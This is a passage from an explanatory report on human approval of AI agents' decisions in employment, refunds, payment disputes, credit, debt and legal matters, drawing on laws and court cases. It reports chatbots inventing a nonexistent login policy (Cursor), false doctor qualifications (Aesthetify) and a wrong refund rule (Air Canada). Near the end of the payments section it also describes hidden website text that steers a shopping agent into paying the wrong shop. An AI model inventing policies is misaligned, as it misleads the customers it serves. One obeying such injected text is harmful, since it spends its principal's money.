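California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

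The employee must receive a separate written notice when she learns of the decision. It must state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a person reviewed and corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of her data that the system used.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her picking rate has been below target for three weeks. The reviewer sees that the scanner records match the score and confirms the dismissal. This arguably satisfies the law, which allows him to check the output against the data that produced it. But if her scanner was faulty, the records will contain the same error as the score. He would probably find out if he asked her or her supervisor, which the law permits but doesn't require. She receives the notice only with the decision, so an employer that wants to avoid wrongful dismissals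 should have somebody talk to her before deciding.

Employers may also dispute whether they relied "primarily" on the software. The law doesn't define the word, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. But once the employee's side has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. If a manager can't explain a dismissal without referring to the software's score, the employer will have trouble proving that it didn't primarily rely on the software.

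The law is narrower than the bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he called that bill "overly broad" and complained that it imposed notices on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The vetoed bill also covered hiring and independent contractors, which the new law does not. Successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that during 2026 legislators also removed account deactivation from the main duties, replaced a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description, and dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages under the law. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

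SB 947 won't help most people who drive for apps in California when software closes their accounts, because they work as contractors. It won't help job applicants rejected by software either, although the state's privacy regulations may entitle them to opt out or appeal.

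## What must a person approve when money is at stake?

A person should approve large or unusual payments, and any refusal of money that the customer may be owed. In employment, refusals are the decisions that most need a person, but with money, granting a request can do as much damage as refusing it. An AI agent can usually pay small sums under a written rule, stop money from leaving an account and collect evidence on its own. However, waiting for approval sometimes harms the customer more than a mistake would.

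### Refunds and approval limits

A shop's agent can refund a late parcel by itself if a written rule sets the sum. A person should approve larger refunds, and should also decide whether to refuse a refund when the facts are disputed, such as whether a parcel arrived damaged. A three-week wait for €1,100 does more harm than a three-day wait for €20 if the customer's new washing machine doesn't work and she can't afford another until the shop pays her back.

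The simplest control is a limit on each transaction. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to €50, and a customer reports a missing item ten times in a month and gets €45 back each time. Every refund is within the limit, but the shop has paid out €450 and nobody has looked at the account. If the shop also caps refunds at €100 per customer in any 30 days, the agent can issue the first two, which total €90. The third would bring the total to €135, so it goes to a person.

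The period should be any 30 days rather than a calendar month, or the customer could collect €90 on 31 January and another €90 on 1 February. The shop should also add up refunds by the card or bank account that receives them, since one person can open five customer accounts. The agent can also get around a limit by accident. It might settle a €90 complaint with two refunds of €45, or repeat a refund because the payment system was slow to confirm the first. The payment system should therefore enforce the limits, regardless of the agent's instructions. A daily cap on the agent's total payouts is also useful. If a faulty rule refunded €45 to 2,000 customers overnight, the shop would lose €90,000 without breaching either of the other limits.

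The right cap depends on what a review costs. If an employee needs €8 worth of time to check a €45 claim, and always gets it right, checking saves money once more than about 18 percent of such claims are false. Hardly any shop will see that rate among customers' first claims in a month, but some may see it among fifth claims. A claim over the cap should go to a person rather than be refused automatically, because a family that orders groceries three times a week will have more missing items than most customers.

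Limits on payment amounts work poorly against fraud that redirects money. Suppose a fraudster gets into a pensioner's account and asks the agent to change the bank details for her pension. The change moves no money, so it passes any limit, and then €1,900 goes to the fraudster at the end of the month. A person should approve a change like this, and only after calling the customer on a number that the company held before the request, because the fraudster could have supplied any number given in the same chat as the new bank details.

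| Limit | Example | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per transaction | €50 per refund | A single large mistake or false claim | Ten refunds of €45 |
| Cumulative amount per customer | €100 in any 30 days | Repeated small claims | One person with several accounts |
| New payee | Any first payment above €200 | A large transfer to a fraudster's account | A first payment of €20, then a large one |
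| Changed bank details | Any change to where money goes | Redirected refunds, wages and invoices | A change that a fraudster has talked the customer into confirming |

A company can close the gap in the third row by treating a payee as new for a few weeks. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to offer a check that the payee's name matches the account, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). That check helps with mistyped account numbers and false names, but not when a fraudster uses his own name and pretends to sell the customer a car.

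### Disputed payments in the EU

In any payment dispute, an agent can do what the bank's agent did for the cardholder and can also pay small claims. The agent should get a person's approval before refusing a claim. Delay leaves the customer without the disputed money, and the law sets a deadline.

Under the EU's current second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. The cardholder reported her €480 payment on a Saturday evening, so if it was unauthorised, the bank has until the end of Monday to refund it. Keeping the claim open over the weekend, which is the bank's safe default, doesn't meet that deadline. If the case is tenth in the officer's queue and she reaches it on Tuesday, the bank is already late. The bank could avoid this by having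 the agent provisionally credit the money on Monday afternoon if no officer has decided by then.

The EU is replacing this directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October and that Parliament still has to adopt the text. The Paypers gives 14 December as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start between November 2028 and January 2029.

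The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text negotiators agreed, would change the cardholder's case considerably. Before concluding that a customer authorised a payment or was grossly negligent, a bank would have to invite her to describe the events leading up to it and take her answer into account. If she didn't answer, her silence alone wouldn't be enough for the bank to decide against her. The summary that left out the call from "the bank's security team" would be hard to defend under this rule.

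That call might also entitle her to the whole €480. When a fraudster impersonates a consumer's own bank through a channel that appears to belong to it, such as its telephone number, the bank must refund the consumer in full, even if she authorised the payment herself. This doesn't apply if the bank proves that she committed fraud or was grossly negligent. She must notify the bank and report the fraud to the police without undue delay. The bank has 15 business days from receiving the police report to refund her or justify a refusal. An agent that takes her claim on Saturday should therefore tell her about the police report that day, because leaving it to an officer a week later would delay her money by a week.

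A person should decide whether a defrauded customer was grossly negligent, because no simple rule settles it. The text's preamble lists possible factors, such as how sophisticated the fraud was, whether she had fallen for the same trick before, whether the bank gave her a specific warning, and any known characteristics that made her easier to deceive. The refund articles themselves don't require a person to weigh these factors. If software alone refuses the refund claim, the conditions are in Article 22 of the GDPR.

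The agreed text of the regulation requires free human support for only two purposes, reporting a lost, stolen or misused means of payment and asking the bank to unblock one. The provision gives customers no right to a person when they want to discuss a loan or a fee. The European Parliament's press release, *Payment services deal*, describes the requirement more broadly, saying that users must have access to human support and "not only chatbots". The bank must offer human support at least during business hours, in an official language of the country where it provides the service. Customers must be able to submit reports and unblocking requests at any hour, so an agent could take a cardholder's report on Saturday evening, but the bank could leave her without a person until Monday.

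### When a chatbot does not recognise a dispute

In the United States, Regulation E sets the procedure for handling errors in electronic payments from consumers' accounts, including unauthorised payments. Credit cards have a separate procedure. The customer must notify the bank, orally or in writing, within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error. She must identify herself and her account and explain why she thinks there is an error, but she doesn't have to use the word "dispute" or cite the regulation.

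The bank must then investigate and reach a conclusion within ten business days. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within those ten business days and lets the customer use the money during the investigation. The limit is 90 days instead of 45 for new accounts, foreign transfers and debit card purchases in shops. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it, and report its results within three business days of finishing the investigation. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that she can ask for the documents it relied on.

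Suppose a customer types to her bank's chatbot on Monday 1 June 2026, "There's a $480 transfer here I never made." The chatbot recognises the word "transfer", shows her the last ten transactions and asks whether that solved her problem. She closes the app, believing she has reported the transfer. If her message counts as notice, the bank should decide her claim or give her a provisional credit by 15 June, but nobody there knows about the deadline. If it doesn't count, the 60 days she has to report the transfer may run out while she waits for an answer.

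Regulation E doesn't mention chatbots, so banks might argue about which of these is right. The official commentary lets a bank require customers to report errors to a particular telephone number or address, but only if it has reasonable procedures for referring people who try another way. A bank whose chatbot neither takes the report nor gives the customer the number would be in a weak position. The wording on the limits to a customer's own losses is even clearer. Notice takes effect once the customer has done what is reasonably necessary to inform the bank, whether or not any particular employee receives the information.

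Under those limits, a few days' confusion can cost a customer hundreds of dollars. If she reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft, she can lose at most $50. If she reports it later, she can lose up to $500, or more if she lets the 60 days pass. Suppose the chatbot misunderstands her on Monday and she only reaches an employee on Friday. She could lose up to $450 more if the bank doesn't count Monday's chat as her report. If she sues, a bank that neither gave a provisional credit in time nor investigated in good faith can owe her three times her losses.

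An agent that can act should do better than the chatbot in this example. It can record the time of the report, open the case, stop further transfers and issue the provisional credit, which the bank can take back later if it finds no error. A person should approve any finding that there was no error. The bank should also set the agent to open a dispute whenever a customer says she doesn't recognise a payment, even if many of these customers have forgotten a subscription. An unnecessary case takes the bank a few minutes to handle, and the customer can withdraw it.

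The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described this danger in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023). It estimated that 37 percent of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and warned that banks could break the law if their chatbots failed to recognise when customers were invoking their rights. The report concerns older software, and current language models probably understand "a transfer I never made" more reliably. But even a model that understands the phrase can't open a case if the bank hasn't connected it to the disputes system.

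In August 2024, the CFPB said it was planning rules or guidance against unhelpful chatbots, but its leadership changed in early 2025 before it proposed a rule. In May 2025, it withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects and said it would issue new guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce compliance burdens. A bank can therefore expect less pressure from the CFPB over its chatbot than in 2023. But the deadlines haven't changed, because they never depended on the report, and customers can sue over them without the CFPB.

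### Suspected fraud and blocked accounts

When a bank suspects fraud before a payment has left, its agent can hold the payment and ask the customer about it. In principle, a person should then decide whether to release or refuse it. But an instant transfer must reach the recipient within ten seconds, which is too short for a person to decide, so software has to do it and a person can only get involved afterwards.

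Under the Council of the EU's text of the coming EU regulation, a bank may refuse or suspend a payment by solely automated means only if suitable measures protect the customer's rights and interests. The bank must give the customer the reason for a refusal, unless other law prevents it, and explain how to have the assessment corrected or the decision reversed. An unusual payment isn't by itself enough reason to suspect fraud. With slower transfers, the bank should make reasonable efforts to contact the customer before it decides, and the customer must be able to reply at any time.

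Suppose a woman is transferring a €9,000 deposit for a flat, and the seller will accept another buyer at 5 p.m. If the bank refuses the transfer at 4:10 p.m. and no officer reads her reply until the next morning, she loses the flat. A general queue for fraud cases won't prevent this. The agent should ask whether the payment has a deadline and put urgent cases first. However, fraudsters also tell their victims that a payment is urgent, so the agent must not treat a deadline as a reason to release the money.

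The regulation also gives a bank some time to intervene before a fraudster can empty an account. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits, and an increase made remotely takes effect after four hours. They can shorten or switch off this delay, but the first such change also takes four hours. If a caller persuades a customer to raise her limit from €1,000 to €9,000, an employee has four hours to telephone her. If this happens at three in the morning, the delay helps only if an employee is working or the system extends the hold until one is.

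Blocking a card is usually a sensible precaution for the first hour, but the block does more harm the longer it lasts. Under the agreed text, a bank that blocks a card or other payment instrument must reassess its reasons within two business days, but the text doesn't say that a person must do this. If software blocks a card at six on Friday evening, the bank could wait until the end of Tuesday. A customer with no other card might spend four days unable to buy food or fill her car. The agent can reduce the harm by allowing small payments to shops she uses regularly, and a person should approve keeping the block beyond the next business day.

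Closing an account has longer effects, because the customer may have trouble opening another. The regulation will require banks to share information about suspected fraud, but it prohibits them from ending a customer relationship solely because of another bank's report, without assessing the information themselves. The preamble also calls for a detailed investigation before a bank withdraws its services. An agent that closes an account immediately after reading another bank's warning would be unlikely to meet that standard.

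A bank's agent must also be careful what it explains. Anti-money-laundering law prohibits banks from telling a customer that they have reported her transactions to the authorities or are considering doing so. If the agent can read the whole file, a customer who keeps asking why her account is blocked might learn about a report. The bank should deny the agent access to such reports and give it an approved explanation. The employee who takes over needs access to the file to know more than the agent does.

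### Selling financial services through a chatbot

Since 19 June 2026, EU consumers have had a right to human intervention when a company sells them financial services through online tools. Directive 2023/2673 created this right by adding Article 16d to the Consumer Rights Directive. Companies must explain a proposed contract well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023), a consumer dealing with a chatbot or robo-adviser can ask for a person to step in so that she better understands how the contract would affect her finances.

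A consumer has the right to ask for a person before she signs and, in justified cases, afterwards. That person must speak the language the company used to give her the contract information. The right applies only on request, so an agent may handle the whole sale of a travel insurance policy if the customer never asks for a person. Once she asks, "Could I talk to someone about whether this covers my back problem?", the agent should stop selling. It shouldn't press her by citing the policy's popularity or a price that is about to expire.

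Article 16d sets no time limit for connecting a customer to a person. Waiting does little harm if the offer stays open, so the company should freeze the price until she has spoken to somebody. The directive covers services that other EU laws don't cover or cover only in part, so a more specific law may apply instead. Member states had to pass laws implementing it by 19 December 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023).

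### Refusing credit

A person should approve a refusal of credit, or at least be ready to reconsider it. The agent can collect payslips, check that the form is complete and explain what the lender requires. It can also grant small loans that clearly meet written criteria, but a borrower who can't afford the instalments may be worse off than one the lender refused. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) therefore allows lenders to grant credit only if their assessment indicates the borrower is likely to repay it.

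The same directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant about the automated processing and this right. Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" offers, but not mortgages.

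The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The lender whose officer spent ten minutes on each application could argue that Article 22 didn't apply to its refusals, but it can't argue that here, because the agent's recommendation was still part of the assessment. Lenders also have less reason to dispute whether a score bought from another company counts as a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, since the applicant can ask for a review either way.

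The directive also bars lenders from using special categories of data, such as health data, or information from social networks in the assessment. If an applicant tells the agent that she missed two payments during cancer treatment, the reviewer may not take the treatment into account, even though it would help her case. The lender could instead ask her to show that her income fell for four months and has since recovered, which would give the reviewer the relevant financial facts without the diagnosis.

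How much a delay matters depends on what the loan is for. An applicant who wants a new kitchen can wait two weeks for a review, but one whose car has broken down may lose her job in that time. The agent can ask what the loan is for when the applicant requests a review. It should not suggest that she reapply for a smaller amount unless she wants to, since she may lose the review of her first application.

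### Hardship and debt

When a borrower says he can't pay, the agent can stop the reminders, grant a payment break that the written policy offers everyone, and give him the number of a debt advice service. A person should approve a refusal of help, any repayment plan that depends on the borrower's circumstances, and every step towards court or a debt collector. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to have policies for showing reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before they start enforcement. Forbearance can mean extending the term, lowering the interest, pausing payments or forgiving part of the debt, and choosing between these takes discretion.

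An agent can harm a borrower by getting him to agree to a repayment he can't afford. Suppose he has €1,700 a month, pays €850 in rent and needs €700 for food, heating and travel, which leaves €150. The agent asks whether he could manage €200 a month, and he agrees because he is ashamed and wants the conversation to end. The lender's system records a successful arrangement, but two months later he has missed a payment or fallen behind with his rent. Before suggesting a figure, the agent should subtract essential spending from income, and it should pass the case to a person if the remainder doesn't cover the instalment.

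Delay usually costs a borrower in difficulty more than it costs the lender, because interest and fees continue. If a lender charges €15 for each weekly reminder and takes three weeks to answer a request for help, it adds €45 to a debt the borrower already couldn't pay. Stopping both interest and fees from the moment the borrower asks for help is a cheap, safe default, and it also removes the lender's reason to answer slowly.

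### Payments that an agent starts for a customer

Some customers now use their own AI agent to shop and pay for them, so the bank or shop may never deal with the customer directly. The agent can compare products and fill a basket, but the customer should approve the purchase, either item by item or by setting limits in advance. Waiting for approval matters less here than in other cases, except when the agent is supposed to buy something scarce, such as concert tickets, the moment it goes on sale.

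Payment protocols for AI agents are meant to record this approval in a form that others can check. Google published one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It uses *mandates*, which are digital records that are cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected.

If the customer is present, the shop's software first signs a basket listing the exact items and price. The customer then reviews and signs it on her own device. The signed basket is called the *cart mandate*, and it shows that she approved, for example, one pair of black headphones for €139 from a particular shop.

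If the customer won't be present, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It describes what the agent may buy and can include conditions such as which shops it may use, whether she must be able to return the goods, and when the permission expires. The agent drafts the description of her wishes in ordinary language, and she confirms it. The agent can then buy something that fits without asking her again. The card network and the bank receive a separate *payment mandate*, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present, so they can treat the payment as riskier if she wasn't.

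An intent mandate needs the same limits as a refund agent. "Headphones up to €150" doesn't limit the number of pairs, so an agent that buys ten pairs after a technical fault could spend €1,500 without exceeding that price. The customer should limit the total spend as well as the price, and have the agent ask her before it pays a shop she has never used.

A signed mandate is good evidence that somebody used the customer's device or key to approve certain words. It doesn't prove that the customer did this herself, or that nobody deceived her. Under current EU law, the record of an authenticated payment is not necessarily sufficient proof that the customer authorised it, and the new regulation keeps this rule. If a caller persuaded her to sign a mandate for a €900 "security deposit", the signature would be valid, but the bank would still have to ask her what happened.

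A signed mandate also doesn't show that the agent bought what the customer meant. Suppose she asks for a quiet hotel near the station for under €120, and the agent books a room for €115 above a nightclub. The mandate may read "hotel near station, maximum €120" because the agent left out "quiet" when it drafted the text and she didn't notice. The shop, the bank and the company behind the agent can each point to a valid signature, and the protocol doesn't specify which of them should bear the loss. The mandate also doesn't help if the hotel is closed when she arrives, which is an ordinary dispute about a service she paid for and didn't get.

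The case is harder if a fraudulent website contains hidden text that causes her agent to pay the wrong shop. Under the Council of the EU text, a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent. She could argue that the website's owner did this by manipulating her agent. The bank could reply that her agent made the payment within the limits she had signed. This provision doesn't mention AI agents, so courts may have to decide.

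The EU requires strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, for most electronic payments. For online payments, the customer's approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. A cart mandate can meet this rule because it contains both, but an intent mandate often contains only a maximum price and a kind of shop. The rules exempt payments that the payee initiates without the payer's involvement, such as a monthly subscription, but it is unclear whether a purchase by the customer's own agent is exempt too. Until that is settled, a bank in the EU would be safer asking the customer to confirm the final amount and payee, even if she has signed an intent mandate.

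When such a payment ends in a dispute, the disputes officer needs both the mandate and the customer's original instructions to the agent. If she had only the mandate, she would see a maximum of €120 and a booking for €115, and she would refuse the claim without learning that the customer had asked for a quiet room.

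## What must a person handle in contracts and legal matters?

A person should approve any promise or legal step that a company's written rules don't cover, because courts have held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. People also need to handle messages that have a legal effect as soon as the company's AI agent receives them. If customers ask for legal advice, the law may restrict who can answer.

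### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date, but linked to a page that said the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the lower fare on 17 November.

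Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada also failed to explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another.

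The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. It based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. The tribunal did not say that the chatbot had changed the contract, but the damages were roughly what Moffatt would have saved if the chatbot's answer had been true. Another airline might do better in a similar case, because small claims decisions don't bind other courts and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on.

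Moffatt's complaint did reach people at Air Canada. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it, but the airline still didn't pay. If the employee had been able to approve a refund of $650, there would probably have been no case.

### When an agent's words commit the company

A German court has since rejected similar defences in more detail. Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, its chatbot said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and then named two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man has completed specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour in May 2026.

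Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the website texts behind it were correct, and that users know AI makes mistakes. The court answered that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. It should have done so before launch, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The court also saw no reason to assume that users check a chatbot's answers, and thought many trust a computer more than a person. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that another German court rejected a similar defence in June, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries.

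The Hamm judgment orders Aesthetify to stop making the false claims or face a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach. It doesn't settle when a misled customer can claim compensation, or whether a company is responsible for a false statement that a user provoked with a leading question. The judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Still, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this case and Moffatt's as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a website.

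Whether an agent's words form a contract generally depends on what a reasonable customer would have understood, so a shop that lets software take orders can't refuse to honour an order just because no employee saw it. The main exception is a mistake that the customer noticed or should have noticed. If a customer gets an agent to write that a €900 phone costs €1, a court is unlikely to enforce that price, but it may well enforce €810, which looks like an ordinary discount.

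A Canadian case from 2026 falls between these extremes. BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his 2021 car and booked an appointment to complete the deal. The figure was high, but a private seller might easily have believed it. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that an employee later withdrew the offer, explaining that the chatbot had confused the customer's loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, so no court decided whether it was binding.

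The dealership could have avoided the problem by having an employee approve each price and having the chatbot mention this step beforehand. From a message such as "A colleague must confirm this price before we can buy your car", the customer can see that he doesn't have a deal yet. A general notice that AI can make mistakes will probably protect the company much less, because it doesn't identify which statements are provisional.

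An agent can also invent a rule that harms customers. In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that a new login policy was responsible. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Fortune reports that the policy did not exist and Sam was an AI bot. The news spread quickly and many users cancelled.

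A company generally can't impose a new restriction on existing customers just by mentioning it in a support email, so the invented policy probably had no legal force. But the customers who left had no reason to know that. An agent should state company policy only from text that a person has approved, and pass the question to an employee if it finds none. In this case, an employee might also have discovered that the logouts were a fault.

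### Contractual steps that need a person

The agent should not change standard terms on its own. Suppose a gym's agent agrees to let a hesitant customer leave whenever she likes, although the standard contract runs for 12 months at €40 a month. If she leaves after two months, the gym must either give up €400 or dispute a promise recorded in its own chat log. The agent can offer variations that the company has approved, such as a free first month. A person should approve anything else and record it where the billing department will see it.

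A person should also decide whether the company admits fault. If a customer reports that a heater set fire to her kitchen, the agent can say it is sorry about the fire, tell her to stop using the heater, and ask for photographs. It shouldn't admit fault, because it can't know whether the heater caused the fire, and the company's insurer may refuse to pay if the company admits liability without the insurer's consent. The agent shouldn't deny fault either, because the customer may believe it and drop a valid claim.

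An agent can waive a €5 late fee under a written rule, but a person should decide whether to waive a larger or disputed debt. Companies should take more care when the customer gives something up, as usually happens in a settlement. Air Canada said it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt had not accepted. If the chatbot had offered the coupon "in full settlement" and Moffatt had clicked "accept", Moffatt might have lost a claim worth $650.88. A person should approve the sum and wording of a settlement, and the customer should have several days to take advice.

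A company that wrongly ends a contract for breach can itself be liable. If a telephone company cuts off a customer over an unpaid bill that turns out to be incorrect, she may be able to claim compensation. The agent can send reminders and record her explanation. Before ending the contract, a person should check that she really broke it and that the company gave her whatever notice the contract or the law requires.

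### Messages that start a legal clock

Some messages from customers, such as payment disputes, have a legal effect whether or not the company agrees. If a company invites customers to write to its agent, it will struggle to argue that a message arrived only when an employee read it. The table lists five other kinds of message, with example time limits that vary by country and type of contract.

| Message | What a customer might write | Example of the time limit | What the agent does, and who takes over |
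|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or cancellation | "I've changed my mind about the chair" | EU online purchases: refund within 14 days | Confirms the date and arranges the return; a person decides any refusal |
| Formal complaint | "Three weeks and nobody has fixed this" | EU payment services: normally 15 business days to reply | Opens a complaint and gives a reference number; complaints team |
| Data access request | "What have you got on file about me?" | GDPR: normally one month | Logs the request; data protection team |
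| Threat of suit | "You'll be hearing from my lawyer" | Often a date set in the letter | Saves the records; legal team, the same day |
| Court documents | An uploaded claim form | US federal courts: normally 21 days from service to answer | Saves the file and gives the correct address; legal team, the same day |

The agent has to judge messages by their meaning rather than by keywords, as withdrawal from a purchase shows. In the EU, a consumer who buys goods online usually has 14 days from delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. Suppose an armchair arrives on 2 November, and at 10 p.m. on 16 November the customer tells the shop's agent that she has changed her mind. The agent offers her a discount, and she closes the chat without replying. She has probably withdrawn in time, since the law requires only a clear statement. The shop must refund her by 30 November, although it may wait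 until she returns the chair or proves that she has sent it. If the system recorded only an unanswered discount offer, the shop's staff will not know to expect the chair.

A customer who withdraws from a contract in a shop's chat has to prove that she did so, but the shop holds the chat log. The agent should therefore email her a copy of her message with the date and time. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required an online withdrawal function for consumer contracts made through a website or app, and the company must confirm each withdrawal in the same way. Customers can still withdraw in their own words, so an agent that replies only "please use the button" could cause a customer to miss the withdrawal deadline.

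Customers rarely use the legal name for what they want. A rejected applicant who asks a screening chatbot, "Can I see how you scored me?" is probably making a data access request. If the agent explains the scoring in general terms and closes the chat, the one-month deadline for responding still applies. If the agent is unsure, it can ask, "Would you like a copy of the data we hold about you?", but it should log the first message as a possible request before waiting for a reply. Complaints need the same approach, because a customer who writes "this is ridiculous" may not know that a formal procedure exists.

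When someone threatens to sue, the company should stop automatically deleting chat logs, including those it would normally delete for privacy reasons, because it may have to produce them in court. Such a dispute can move fast. The consumer association wrote to Aesthetify on 10 April 2025, giving it until 24 April to sign a binding promise not to repeat the false claims and asking for €260 in costs. Aesthetify corrected its chatbot but didn't sign or pay. The association set one more deadline and then sued. The Hamm court held that correcting the chatbot wasn't enough to remove the risk of repetition. Somebody on the legal team would have known about the missing signature, whereas an engineer might reasonably have thought that the correction settled the matter.

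The law often prescribes how to deliver, or "serve", court documents. In England, for example, a claimant can normally serve a company by email only if the company has agreed. An agent that replies "Thank you, we accept these documents" could start a dispute over whether the company has agreed. The agent should instead say that it can't accept service, give the correct address, and send the file to the legal team anyway. If the company ignores the file and the service turns out to be valid, the court may decide the case without hearing the company's side.

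For all five, the log should contain the customer's exact words, the time, any files, and the name of the employee who takes over. The deadline should run from the customer's message, even if that employee opens the case three days later.

### Where legal information becomes legal advice

An agent usually gives general information when its answer would be the same for everybody. It gives legal advice when it applies the law to one person's facts and tells them what to do. For example, "Tenants can normally end this kind of lease with three months' notice" is information, while "Your landlord broke clause 8 when he let himself in, so you can leave tomorrow without paying" is advice. Drafting is harder to classify, because an agent that fills in a standard letter has to choose which facts and claims to include.

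Who may give legal advice depends on the country. American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law but define it differently. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people may do certain things, such as conduct a case in court. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a website that assembled contracts from customers' answers, because the site worked with typical situations and did not examine an individual's legal position. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model that assesses a tenant's claim from her account of what happened.

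A bank's or shop's AI agent can explain the company's procedures and customers' general rights, but it shouldn't advise a customer on whether she has a case against the company. If the agent tells her "you have no claim", she may mistake the company's view for neutral legal advice. Once a person has decided the company's position, the agent can pass it on, and should say that it is the company's view.

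New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make the owner or operator of a chatbot liable for "substantive" answers that only a licensed professional may give. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, notes that this includes companies that deploy a chatbot but not developers that only license the technology to them. The bill would let people sue for damages themselves. The law firm Dechert notes that it covers professions such as medicine and engineering as well as law.

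Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where lawful information ends. That criticism seems fair, because the bill might lead a cautious bank to stop its agent from telling the cardholder about her right to a refund, which would leave her worse off. The bill has been in the Senate Rules Committee since 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026.

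In March 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI over the same issue in a federal court in Illinois. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT, abuse of process and interference with a contract. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer for good in 2024. She later wanted to reopen it, but a lawyer declined, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. She then turned to ChatGPT. According to the complaint, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she used it for 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other filings, and then for a new lawsuit.

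OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a "person", and that OpenAI isn't responsible for what Dela Torre did with ChatGPT's advice (*OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In Hamm, the chatbot's status as a tool was a reason to hold its operator responsible. The two positions are compatible, because Aesthetify used its chatbot to speak to its own patients, whereas Dela Torre chose to file the motions. A law firm that puts an agent on its website and invites clients to rely on it would be closer to Aesthetify's position.

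### DoNotPay and Garfield.Law

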